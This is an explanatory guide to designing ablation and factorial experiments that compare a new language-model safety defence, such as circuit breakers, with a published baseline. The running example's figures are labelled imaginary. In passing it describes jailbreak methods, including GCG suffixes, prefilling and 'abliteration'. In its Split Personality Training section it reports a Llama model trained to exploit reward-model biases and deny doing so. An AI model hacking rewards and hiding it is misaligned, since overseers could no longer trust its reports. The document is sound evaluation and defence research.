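# How to design ablations that compare a new AI safety method with a published baseline

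## What a comparison of two defences has to explain

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a machine-learning method and measures how the results change. Researchers run ablations to find out which part of a method is responsible for its results. This question often arises with defences for language models, which are training methods or added components meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. A typical paper proposes a new defence, compares it with a published baseline, and reports that fewer attacks get through the new one. The baseline is an earlier defence that other researchers have described in print and often released as weights or code.

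The new defence nearly always differs from the baseline in several ways at once. It may use a new training objective, read different parts of the model's internals and train for longer. If the measurements are sound, the comparison shows that the whole package beats the old one. It doesn't show which change made the difference, and the next researcher usually needs to know that. If longer training accounts for all of the gain, the new objective adds nothing, and training the old defence for longer would have given the same result.

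### The parts of a defence

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens and predicts the next token. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for it, called activations. The activations hold what the network has computed about the text so far.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Attackers get round these refusals with jailbreaks, which include disguised prompts, strings of odd characters found by automated search, and direct tampering with the model's internals. Many defences start from a model that already refuses and fine-tune it, training it a little more on a small new dataset. Fine-tuning minimises a quantity called the loss function. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a few examples and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower it. Designers change how the defended model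 behaves by writing a different loss function.

Changing every weight in a model with billions of them takes a lot of compute and can damage abilities unrelated to safety. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains small adapters. It adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W, so the layer computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

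A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to tell harmful text from harmless text. It can serve as a defence by itself if the system cuts off an answer as soon as the probe flags it. Some loss functions also use activations. For both probes and losses, researchers have to choose which layers and token positions to take activations from and how to pool them. These choices are called the probe features in both cases.

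A fair test of a defence measures two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that a judge, another model or a person, counts as harmful. A lower ASR is better for the defence. But a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero and be useless, so the test also needs the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses or blocks.

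### Circuit breakers, a typical baseline

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced a defence that makes a good target for later papers because it has public code, a short recipe and a striking headline number. They assumed that attacks vary endlessly but that the internal states in which a model writes harmful text don't depend on the attack used, so they trained against those states instead of against specific attacks.

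The method needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set holds examples that put the model into the harmful states. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and harmful answers to them, then removed examples worded too much like those in HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests they later used for testing. Llama-3 refuses harmful requests well, which keeps it from reaching those states, so they deleted the requests from its examples and kept only the harmful answers. The retain set holds text on which the model should not change: ordinary instruction-following conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and, for Llama-3, extra examples of proper refusals.

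Training then compares two versions of the model, the frozen original and a copy with LoRA adapters. Step t of T goes like this:

1. Draw a batch x_s from the circuit-breaker set and a batch x_r from the retain set.
2. Run both batches through both versions and collect the activations, rep_orig and rep_cb.
3. Compute the rerouting loss on the harmful batch: L_s = ReLU(cos(rep_orig(x_s), rep_cb(x_s))).
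4. Compute the retain loss on the harmless batch: L_r = ‖rep_orig(x_r) − rep_cb(x_r)‖₂.
5. Set the two weights, c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T, where α is a constant that the researcher picks.
6. Adjust the adapters to lower the total, L = c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r.

The rerouting loss uses the cosine between the new activations on harmful text and the original ones. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative beyond that. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the loss pushes the new activations away from the original ones only until the two are at right angles. It doesn't specify where the activations should go instead. The retain loss measures how far the activations on harmless text have moved from their original values, using L2 (straight-line) distance.

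Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3 for 150 steps with α = 10. At the first step, the rerouting loss therefore has a weight of about 9.97 and the retain loss about 0.03. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. As the weights shift, training goes from mainly breaking the harmful states to increasingly repairing collateral damage. The low retain weight does little harm at the start because fresh LoRA adapters change nothing, so the retain loss begins at zero.

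Several settings in this recipe seem minor but will matter a good deal to anyone who tries to beat it. The rerouting loss is computed from layers 10 and 20, over the tokens of both the user's text and the assistant's. The adapters are in all the linear layers from 0 to 20. Each model trained for 20 minutes on a single A100, a standard data-centre GPU. A count of the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training has to include the frozen original model's passes over the data, even though that copy is never updated.

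Zou and colleagues tested two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, and compared the Mistral results with those of R2D2, an earlier Mistral model trained against simulated attacks (adversarial training). The ASR figures below are averages over ten conditions: nine attacks and the plain request with no attack. MT-Bench scores the quality of a model's conversation on a ten-point scale.

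| Model | Average ASR | Refusals of harmless requests | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.1% | 2.2% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 6.2% | 8.00 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 76.7% | 2.0% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 3.4% | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B, R2D2 | 31.7% | 10.6% | 6.00 |

The drops in average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% and from 76.7% to 9.8% were the main result reported in 2024, and they are large. But the defence also nearly tripled Llama-3's refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real conversations, though from a low start. Success rates against undefended Llama-3 ranged widely, with one attack working 3.7% of the time and another 91.2%. Three attacks, which either tamper with the model's internals or supply the first words of its answer, account for two thirds of the 38.1% average. A different choice of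 attacks would therefore have produced different averages for the same defence.

In the last two rows of the table, circuit breakers beat R2D2 by about 22 points, but the two defences differ in both their losses and their training data. Zou and colleagues also note that R2D2 had supervised fine-tuning only, so the models may differ in more than the defence. They ablated their own method by swapping the loss and parts of the data, but they tested no intermediate versions between R2D2 and circuit breakers.

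### Two numbers and three changes

Suppose now that a later paper proposes a defence that improves on a baseline of this kind. The paper and its figures are imaginary, and the situation is ordinary. Three things differ between the baseline and the new defence, and each of them is a factor in the comparison:

- the loss function (L): the new defence minimises something other than the baseline's loss;
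- the probe features (P): its loss reads other layers or other token positions;
- the training compute (C): it trains with four times as much.

The paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 6% for the new defence and 20% for the baseline. It attributes the difference to the new loss, which is its main contribution.

The two numbers can't support that claim. With three factors, each at the baseline's setting or the new one, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible versions of the defence. Each version that a researcher trains and evaluates is called an arm of the comparison, and the paper reports results for two arms. Those arms differ in all three factors, so their results, 20% and 6%, are equally consistent with any results for the other six versions.

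Perhaps the baseline stopped training too early, and four times the compute would have brought its ASR down to 6% with the old loss and features. Perhaps the new loss caused the improvement. The new loss could also make things worse, if the extra compute lowers the ASR to 3% and the loss raises it back to 6%. The method would then work better without the new loss. Or the new loss might do nothing at the old layers and a great deal at the new ones, so that the gain comes from the combination and can't be divided between the two. This last case is an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another.

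Even in the simplest case, where the three effects add up, the paper supplies one equation (L + P + C = 14 percentage points) with three unknowns. A larger test set, a better judge or twenty repetitions would give more precise estimates of the 20 and the 6, but would not show how the 14 points divide among the three effects. Narrowing that down requires another arm, for example one that keeps the old loss and the old features but uses four times the compute.

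### Lesions, dismantled therapies and the word "ablation"

An extra arm of that sort is called an ablation, a term that came into computing from surgery. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, credit its first use for technical systems to the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who published a tutorial on speech-understanding programs in 1975. These programs combined many modules of knowledge. Newell argued that each module's contribution could be unclear even in an engineered system, and that removing a module and seeing how performance changed was a practical way to learn what it contributed.

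Physiologists had long done the same to animals. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) lists the fruit fly's nervous system and the human brain among the systems studied this way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpretability, explains that when researchers damage a region of the brain and a deficit in behaviour follows, they infer that the region is involved in that behaviour.

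Newell's method needs a system that still runs with a part missing, and a defence often doesn't. It can't be trained without a loss function, and a loss computed on activations has to use activations from some layer. So the ablations that matter in a comparison with a published baseline are mostly replacements, in which the new defence is retrained with the baseline's loss, layers, or amount of training put back in.

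Psychotherapy research is a closer analogy for this experiment than brain surgery, because a therapy, like a defence, is a package that somebody designed. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* distinguishes dismantling studies, which compare the full treatment with a version that lacks at least one component, from additive studies, which add a component to an existing treatment. In a well-known dismantling study of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned patients to all three components of the therapy, two of them, or one. In the running example, a dismantling study would start from the new defence and restore the baseline's parts, and an additive study would start from the baseline and add the new parts.

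A study of dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for borderline personality disorder, is even closer to the example because the full package also involved far more hours. In this study, described in *What Works in the Treatment of Borderline Personality Disorder*, Linehan and colleagues compared the standard package with a version that kept the individual therapy but dropped the skills-training group, and with another built round the skills group. The full package did better than individual therapy alone on self-harm, anxiety and depression. It showed no significant gain over the skills-group version, although patients received an average of 55.3 hours in the full package and 31.7 in the skills-group version. This doesn't prove that the two are equally effective, but a trial comparing only the full package with no treatment would have given no reason to suspect that much of the benefit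 might come from one part.

In research on language models, "ablation" has a second meaning. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a trained network, ablate neurons, layers or directions in the activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two usual ways of doing this, which are to set the component to zero or to replace its values with their average over a set of data. Zeroing tends to give noisy results because it can put the network into a condition that never occurs naturally. Jailbreakers also use ablation, in a technique called "abliteration", to strip refusals out of a model by ablating the internal functions behind them. A paper on defences may therefore use "ablation" for both experiments and attacks.

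The two kinds of experiment can lead to different conclusions about the same part. DETR, a network that finds objects in images, has an encoder that processes the image and a decoder that proposes the objects. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points when its developers removed all the encoder blocks before training, and by 8.2 points when they took predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last. Based on results like these, Hütten and colleagues expected the decoder's attention to be the most sensitive part. But when they zeroed half of the weights feeding the encoder's attention in a trained DETR, the accuracy of its boxes fell by 39 points, more than for any other part they tried. The experiments used different measures and removed different amounts, so the sizes of the drops can't be compared, but the order of importance was reversed. One likely reason is that a network can learn to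 compensate for a missing part during training, but not after training has finished.

Testing whether a new loss function makes a better defence requires a new training run for each arm, because the claim is about what training with that loss produces. These runs needn't take long. If the imaginary baseline trained as fast as circuit breakers did, three of the six missing arms would take 20 minutes each and the other three 80 minutes each, for a total of five hours on one GPU. Running the full set of attacks against the six arms would probably take longer than training them.

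## What it means for one factor to contribute

A factor's contribution is the difference in results between two arms that differ only in that factor. For the new loss function in the running example, it is the ASR of an arm with the old loss minus the ASR of an otherwise identical arm with the new loss. A positive number means the new loss stops more attacks.

This definition requires the two arms to have the same settings for the other factors, but it doesn't specify which settings. Suppose somebody trains the six missing versions of the imaginary defence. The results below are invented, like the paper's 20% and 6%.

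| | Baseline compute | Four times the compute (C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old loss, old features | 20% | 13% |
| New loss (L) | 18% | 11% |
| New features (P) | 16% | 10% |
| New loss and new features (L+P) | 10% | 6% |

With the old features, the new loss lowers the ASR by 2 points at either level of compute. With the new features, it lowers the ASR by 6 points at the baseline's compute and by 4 points at four times that compute. Each of these is a correct value for the new loss's contribution, so a paper that reports one of them has to state the settings of the other two factors.

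Real measurements vary in this way too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of improvements to language-model training, found that most of the improvements it tested gave a small gain that was the same at every scale. The gains from the others depended on the amount of compute, and for those the measured rate of progress depended strongly on which older algorithm was used as the reference.

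### Three accounts of the same 14 points

When each change is made to the published baseline on its own, the new loss contributes 2 points, the new features 4 and the extra compute 7. These are the right figures for someone who already runs the baseline and has time to make only one change, which should be to train for longer.

Another way to calculate the contributions is to start from the complete new defence and undo one change at a time. Restoring the old loss raises the ASR from 6% to 10%, restoring the old features raises it to 11%, and cutting the compute raises it to 10%. So the loss contributes 4 points, the features 5 and the compute 4. Someone adopting the new defence needs these numbers to decide what they can leave out. Extra compute was the largest contributor in the first calculation but ties with the loss for the smallest here, although both calculations use correct measurements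 from the same table.

Neither set of contributions adds up to 14. Both add up to 13, which is a coincidence.

Many ablation tables contain only removals. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) has such a table for its defence of looped language models, which can pass text through the same layers a varying number of times. Removing the loss on response safety raised the average attack success rate (ASR) more than removing any other component. But in the worst of 48 test conditions, the ASR was 24% with the full defence, 47% without that loss, and 59% without a different component, called modulation. Which component matters most therefore depends on the outcome measured as well as on the starting point.

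Researchers also add parts one after another and credit each with the gain at its step. *PlanGuard* (2026), a guardrail that checks the plans of robots and other embodied agents for danger, scored 64.38% before any training (on F1, a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms). A first stage of fine-tuning brought it to 78.96%, learning from a stronger model to 81.47%, and a final stage to 82.25%. Gains of this kind always add up to the total, so the account looks complete. But the first stage also gets the credit for anything that a later stage could have achieved in its place. PlanGuard's stages at least have a natural order. The three changes in the running example have none, and the six possible orders give different answers:

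| Order of adding | Loss | Features | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L, P, C | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| L, C, P | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| P, L, C | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| P, C, L | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| C, L, P | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| C, P, L | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 3.33 | 4.83 | 5.83 |

The bottom row is the Shapley value of each factor. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula, which for n factors is

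φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

S runs over every set of changes that leaves out factor i, |S| is the number of changes in S, and v(S) is the improvement they produce together. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the changes in S come before i. With three factors, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/3 when S contains both other changes, and 1/6 for each of the two sets that contain only one. The new loss therefore contributes 2/3 + 6/6 + 2/6 + 4/3 = 3.33 points.

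The three averages add up to 14. According to *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which applies the method to investment returns, this is one of four properties a good attribution should have, and no other method has all four. A few papers now use Shapley values for ablations. *SaSi* (2025), which presents a method for finding particles in electron-microscope images, reports them for the method's two main components.

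The Shapley value suits questions of credit, such as how to split 14 points fairly among three ideas. It's a poor guide to what to build, since adding the new loss doesn't improve any arm in the table by 3.33 points. Computing it also requires results from all 2ⁿ arms, which a paper could report directly instead.

The hypothetical paper described the new loss as its main contribution, but the loss ranks last in two of the three accounts and ties for last in the third.

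### When one change depends on another

The table supports the claim that the new loss works much better with the new features. At the baseline's compute, the two changes lower the ASR by 2 and 4 points separately and by 10 together, so the interaction is 10 − (2 + 4) = 4 points. At four times the compute, they lower it by 2 and 3 points separately and by 7 together, so the interaction is 2 points.

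*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of which inputs matter to robot-control models, uses the same calculation and interprets the sign. A positive interaction is consistent with parts that complement each other, and a negative one with parts that are redundant or interfere with each other. In the running example, features and compute interact negatively. With the old loss, they lower the ASR by 4 and 7 points separately but by only 10 together, an interaction of −1. With the new loss, the interaction is −3.

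Shapley values don't show how much of a gain comes from interactions between factors, because each factor's total includes its share of those interactions. Two changes that contribute 5 points each independently get the same Shapley values as two changes that contribute nothing alone and 10 points together. Yet dropping one change loses half the gain in the first case and all of it in the second.

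### Points, ratios and odds

So far every contribution has been in percentage points. Some interactions shrink or vanish when the same results are compared as ratios. With the old loss, the new features lower the ASR from 20% to 16% at the baseline's compute and from 13% to 10% at four times that compute. The features seem to help less after longer training because the reduction falls from 4 points to 3, but the share of successful attacks they stop rises slightly, from 20% to 23%.

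The reverse is true of the loss and the compute. With the old features, their contributions add exactly in percentage points, because the new loss makes a 2-point difference whether training is short or long. As ratios, they don't multiply exactly, because 2 points is a tenth of 20% but about a seventh of 13%.

Measured in percentage points, the interaction between loss and features halved with four times the compute. Measured in proportions, the interaction is still present but weakens only slightly. If each change removed a fixed share of the successful attacks, the two together would leave an ASR of 14.4% at the baseline's compute and about 8.5% at four times as much. The actual results were 10% and 6%, or 69% and 71% of the predicted values.

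Statisticians often analyse yes-or-no outcomes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the ASR as a fraction. At low rates, log-odds behave much like the ratio scale. The same interaction is 0.41 in log-odds at the baseline's compute and 0.36 at four times that compute.

Whether to report an effect in percentage points or as a ratio depends on what the reader wants to know. Points are more useful to a company that expects a thousand attacks, because each point represents ten harmful answers on average. Ratios are more useful for judging the attacker's effort. If attempts are independent, halving the ASR doubles the average number of tries needed for one success, whether the ASR falls from 20% to 10% or from 4% to 2%. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends giving the absolute effect first and then the relative one. Its running example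 compares two ways of scheduling computer jobs. The better method cuts the average delay by 6 units (63%) under light load and by 71 units (92%) under heavy load, so load appears to matter much more in the absolute figures than in the relative ones.

An interaction remains under every such change of scale if a modification lowers ASR in one setting and raises it in another, because rescaling never alters which of two arms has the lower ASR.

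### How many arms a factorial design needs

A full factorial design tests every combination of settings. With k factors at two settings each, it takes 2ᵏ arms, before any repeats with other random seeds, so five factors need 32 arms. Testing compute, loss and features would take 8 arms at two settings each and 27 at three.

With three factors, a thorough conventional ablation has the same eight arms as the full design: the baseline, the new defence, three additions and three removals. Testing one change at a time takes fewer arms only when there are more than three factors. With five, it takes 12 arms instead of 32.

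Testing components one at a time can miss interactions that a factorial design would detect. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) makes this point about two components that help only in combination. Adding either one to the baseline would show no improvement. Removing either one from the full system would show a loss, but the loss would look the same if the two components helped independently.

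A full factorial also gives each factor a main effect, which is its average contribution over all settings of the other factors. In the running example, the main effects are 3.5 points for the loss, 5 for the features and 6 for the compute. They describe the average effect to expect from a change when nobody knows which other changes will accompany it. Like the additions and removals, they don't have to add up to 14.

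When the full design is too large, researchers can run a balanced part of it, called a fractional factorial. In the running example, a half fraction could be the arms with L alone, P alone, C alone and all three. For each change, subtracting the average of the arms with it from the average of the arms without it gives 2.5 points for the loss, 4.5 for the features and 7.5 for the compute. The other four arms are equally balanced but give 4.5, 5.5 and 4.5. The estimated effect of the compute is therefore three times that of the loss in the first half and equal to it in the second.

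The disagreement comes from the design, so repeating the runs would not remove it. In the first half, the new loss is present exactly when the features and the compute are both old or both new. The estimate for the loss therefore also contains the interaction between features and compute, and the data from that half can't separate the two effects, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Neither half contains both the published baseline and the complete new defence, which is another reason to run all eight arms when there are only three factors.

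Testing only half the combinations mixes some effects together, but this is less of a problem with more factors. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five improvements to small language models using 16 of the 32 combinations, with two seeds each. The effect of each improvement is mixed only with the interaction of the other four, and the interaction of any two is mixed only with that of the other three. Sengupta therefore had to assume that these higher-order interactions were small.

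One of the five was a gate, a learned switch on the output of the model's attention layers. Adding it alone to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019 on one seed. Averaged over the 16 combinations, adding the gate raised the loss by 0.0018, which is within the margin of error. A paper that tested the gate alone would have reported an improvement, but someone who combined it with the other ingredients would on average have seen none. This doesn't show that removing the gate from the model with all five would help, because the half fraction doesn't include the model with only the other four.

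Many factorial studies, including Sengupta's, report half of the quantity defined above as the interaction, so readers should check which definition a study uses. An interaction of 0.012 in Sengupta's study means that one improvement changes the benefit of another by about 0.024.

### Replay, with two signals and four arms

One full factorial of this kind tested a defence against the side effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless tasks can weaken its refusals, and fine-tuning it on several tasks in a row weakens them further. One remedy is replay, which mixes safety examples into the data for each task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two ways the model can learn from those examples. Supervised exposure trains it to give a supplied answer, which is a refusal for a harmful request and a helpful reply for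 a harmless one. Distillation trains it to match the scores that the original model gave to every possible next token at each point in those answers.

The loss has a term for each, with weights that the researchers set to 0 or 1:

loss = task loss + β · (exposure loss) + α · (distillation loss).

Each of the four arms was run on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with three tasks (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) in three different orders, for a total of 24 training sequences. The replay examples were the same 500 throughout, 350 harmful and 150 harmless. The table gives the ASR on plain harmful requests from HarmBench and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, both averaged over the three orders.

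| | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Neither signal | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Exposure only | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation only | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

On Llama, adding exposure to ordinary fine-tuning lowers the ASR by 37.1 points, adding distillation lowers it by 33.4, and adding both lowers it by only 36.9. Removing exposure from the combination raises the ASR by 3.5 points, and removing distillation does not raise it. Someone who ran only the removals might conclude that neither signal matters much, but dropping both would raise the ASR to 38.3%.

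The combined effect of the two signals is smaller than the sum of their separate effects by 33.6 points on Llama and 29.0 on Mistral. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable because, once distillation has reduced Llama's ASR to 4.9%, exposure can remove at most 4.9 points. The overlap is less pronounced on the ratio scale but still present, since exposure stops 97% of successful attacks when used alone and 71% of those that remain after distillation.

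On Mistral, the interaction would appear on any scale, because distillation lowers the ASR from 69.6% to 46.7% when it is the only signal but raises it from 1.0% to 7.1% when exposure is present. This is probably because distillation pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The original Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests, which is fewer than the damaged model but more than the model that exposure produces.

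A factor can contribute almost nothing on one measure and a lot on another. ASR alone gives no reason to include distillation in the combined method, but adding distillation to exposure cuts refusals of harmless requests from 28.0% to 17.3% on Mistral and from 24.9% to 10.5% on Llama.

The arm with neither signal also differed from the other three in ways unrelated to replay. It grouped its training examples by length and updated the model 936 times per task, while the others used mixed batches and 1,032 updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado noticed this and trained a fifth version that used the replay procedure with both weights set to 0. Its ASR was 71.2% on Mistral and 41.7% on Llama, slightly above the original arm's. The shortfalls grew to 30.6 and 37.0 points, so the conclusions still held after the mismatch was corrected.

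The main weakness is the testing. The requests were fixed and contained no optimised jailbreaks, so the table doesn't show how the two signals would contribute against a determined attacker. The researchers repeated the four arms with other seeds for only one task order, although the order made a large difference to the undefended models.

### Taking Split Personality Training apart

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to catch a model that hides its misbehaviour. They train a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers. They then switch it on and insert a trigger text that introduces a second, honest personality. This personality reviews the answer and ends its review with a flag, PASS or FAIL. Because it runs on the same network, it can use the activations from the answer, including knowledge that the model keeps out of its text.

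The test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented biases in its reward model, the system that grades answers during training, and to deny doing so. The trained reviewer caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. Without the adapter, the same model never admitted exploiting a bias. An ordinary Llama reviewing the same answers flagged 46.1% of those that exploited a bias.

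Dietz and colleagues took the gap between 46.1% and 96.6% as evidence that the method draws on hidden knowledge, but the two arms differ in two factors. The better arm had the special training and also used the poisoned model, which had the knowledge. Testing a clean model with the special training would separate the effects of the two factors.

A member of a later team on the project supplied that arm and two others in *ablating split personality training*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post reports three replacements, all on the 70-billion-parameter Llama:

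- **The personality.** A plain follow-up question from the user took the place of the split-personality text. Reviewers trained either way scored above 92% on the benchmark with all six wordings tested, against 55–77% for an untrained model. On a separate validation set, the follow-up version peaked at 95.2% after one and a half passes through the data, and the original format reached 92.9% after four.
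- **The written review.** An adapter trained to output only the flag scored 93.2% on the validation set, against 92.9% with the review. On the benchmark the averages were within 0.1 points.
- **The poisoned model.** An adapter trained on clean Llama matched the one trained on the poisoned model across the validation measures.

The remaining result is still useful. An adapter that takes little compute to train, using general examples of misbehaviour, can recognise a kind of cheating it never saw in training. But the third replacement undercuts the original explanation, because the clean model had no hidden knowledge to reveal and did just as well. The post concludes that the adapter more probably learns to recognise the cheating from the answer itself. Inside knowledge wasn't necessary for the detector's accuracy, but the poisoned model did seem to reveal some. It mentioned "reward" in 10.8%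 of its reviews, against 0.5% for the clean one, and in one case cited a fictional Oxford study from its training.

The author warns that cheating in this benchmark is relatively obvious, so the discarded parts might matter on a harder one. They might also matter in combination, because each of the three replacements kept the other two parts of the original. Removing parts together can do harm even when removing each separately does not, as happened with exposure and distillation on Llama. Training a clean model with a follow-up question and no review would test this directly.

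### Factors that come as a bundle

In the original Split Personality paper, Dietz and colleagues also ran a small factorial experiment. They varied whether the training examples came from the poisoned model or from ordinary Llama, and whether a mask kept the adapter off for all text before the trigger during training. Without the mask, overall accuracy was 96.0% with either source of examples. With the mask, examples from the poisoned model raised the detection of bad answers from 78.0% to 96.6% but lowered accuracy on clean answers from 91.5% to 78.0%. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

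The comparison measures two changes together, so its result can't be attributed to the source of the examples alone. The set from the poisoned model also left out every topic related to reward hacking, for the good reason that the training shouldn't give away the test.

Sometimes the parts can't be separated even in principle. Suppose the new loss in the running example compares activations from several layers, while the old features come from a single layer. The new loss is then undefined on the old features, so the arms with 18% and 11% can't exist, and it isn't meaningful to ask what the loss contributes without the new features. The six remaining arms still show that, at the baseline's compute, the new features alone add 4 points and the new loss adds 6 on top of them. At four times the compute, the features add 3 points and the loss adds 4.

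A Shapley average is still possible if it covers only the three orders in which the features come before the loss. The loss then gets 4.67 points instead of 3.33, although every remaining arm has the same ASR as before. Anyone who reports such a figure has to say which orders it covers.

If the old loss can't use the new features either, four arms remain, with ASRs of 20%, 13%, 10% and 6%. An honest analysis treats the loss and the features as a single factor, which lowers the ASR by 10 points at the baseline's compute and by 7 at four times that compute. A researcher could rewrite the new loss to run on one layer, but this would create a third loss function, and testing it would provide little evidence about the one in the paper.

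Sengupta handles the problem by describing each of the five improvements as a complete recipe. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, comes with its own learning rate and settings. Another adds expert layers that the model uses selectively, which roughly triples the total number of parameters but hardly changes the number active for any one token. The experts gave the largest gain in the study, and Sengupta notes that the gain could come from the selection, the extra parameters or both.

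## Which version of the published baseline to compare with

In the running example, the 14-point improvement depends on the baseline's ASR being 20%. A researcher can get the baseline's ASR in four ways: copy it from the earlier paper, download the released weights and attack them, retrain the baseline with its official recipe, or adapt the recipe to a new model and new data. Researchers tend to give all four the same label in results tables, such as "circuit breakers", but beating each one supports a different claim.

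| Version of the baseline | What may differ besides the factors under study | What a win over it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printed numbers | Attacks, test requests, judge, and all the details of training | Very little, unless the evaluation was identical |
| Released weights | Training data, training code, unrecorded choices by the developers | The new defence beats the model that people can download |
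| Official recipe, retrained | Errors in the new code, and how well the recipe suits the new model and data | The new defence beats the old recipe as published |
| Recipe retuned for the new setting | How thoroughly the researcher searched for good settings | The new defence beats the old method near its best |

### Numbers from the earlier paper

Copying published scores is the riskiest choice, because two research groups can get different scores for the same model. Zou and colleagues reported an MT-Bench score of 8.05 for undefended Llama-3-8B, while *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reported 6.42. For undefended Mistral-7B, the two scores were 7.60 and 6.38. These gaps of 1.6 and 1.2 points must come from how the two groups ran or scored the test.

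AnchorRep is a LoRA defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of a second, frozen model. The defended Llama-3 scored 6.53, slightly better than the undefended model on the same test. That score would look very poor next to the 8.00 that Zou and colleagues reported for circuit breakers.

Reporting each defence's change from its own undefended model removes some of this problem for MT-Bench, but works less well for attack success. GCG, an attack that searches automatically for a string of odd characters to append to a request, succeeded against undefended Llama-3 5% of the time when Wertheizer and colleagues ran it for 500 steps per request. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) ran it for 1,000 steps with a different judge and got between 16% and 28% in different tables. A defence can't lower a 5% attack success rate by more than 5 points.

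Published numbers are still useful as a target. If a researcher can't reproduce the earlier paper's score for the undefended model, they know before training anything that the evaluations differ.

### Released weights

There is a good case for testing the released weights whenever they exist. Other people use them, and someone already running a circuit-breaker model wants to know whether the new defence is better than that model, however it was trained. Using the released weights also avoids the risk of a careless retraining. The baseline's developers had good reason to make them work well, whereas a researcher with a competing method has less incentive to check whether a retrained baseline is broken. The weights also stay fixed, so results from different papers at least concern the same model.

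Released weights can be misleading, though, when the goal is to find out which factor caused an improvement. Wertheizer and colleagues instead retrained all four earlier defences in their comparison, because they wanted every method to start from the same base and had noticed that the public circuit-breaker weights scored "anomalously high" on MT-Bench. Their own circuit-breaker retraining lowered Llama-3's score by 0.18, from 6.42 to 6.24, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported a drop of 0.05.

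A loss that disrupts harmful states and is otherwise meant to keep activations unchanged has no obvious way to make a model better at conversation. An unusually high conversation score therefore suggests that the released model differs from the undefended one in some other respect, perhaps its training data. If a researcher compared the released model with a new defence trained from scratch, the estimated effect of the new loss would include that difference.

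### The official recipe, retrained

Retraining puts the baseline and the new defence on the same base model, but a baseline said to follow "the official recipe" often follows it only loosely. For circuit breakers on Llama-3, Wertheizer and colleagues kept the 150 steps and the α of 10, but they list layers 18–30 as the targets of the loss, where Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20. They also trained all four earlier defences on text from a dataset called WildGuardMix, which makes those four easier to compare with one another but departs from each one's published recipe. They trained AnchorRep, the new defence, on other text, including 30 harmful requests from the same pool as the test requests, though not the same ones.

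The retrained circuit breakers stopped all 100 GCG attacks aimed directly at the defended Llama-3. They also garbled 77.1% of the replies to OR-Bench Hard, a set of 1,320 harmless requests that look harmful. The over-refusal rate on the same requests fell from 66.0% to 17.4%, so a paper that reported only refusals would have shown a large improvement.

This defence disrupts the states behind harmful text and may treat a borderline request as harmful, so some garbling is expected. But the 77.1% could also come from the changed layers or the changed data. Running the released weights on the same requests would help separate these explanations.

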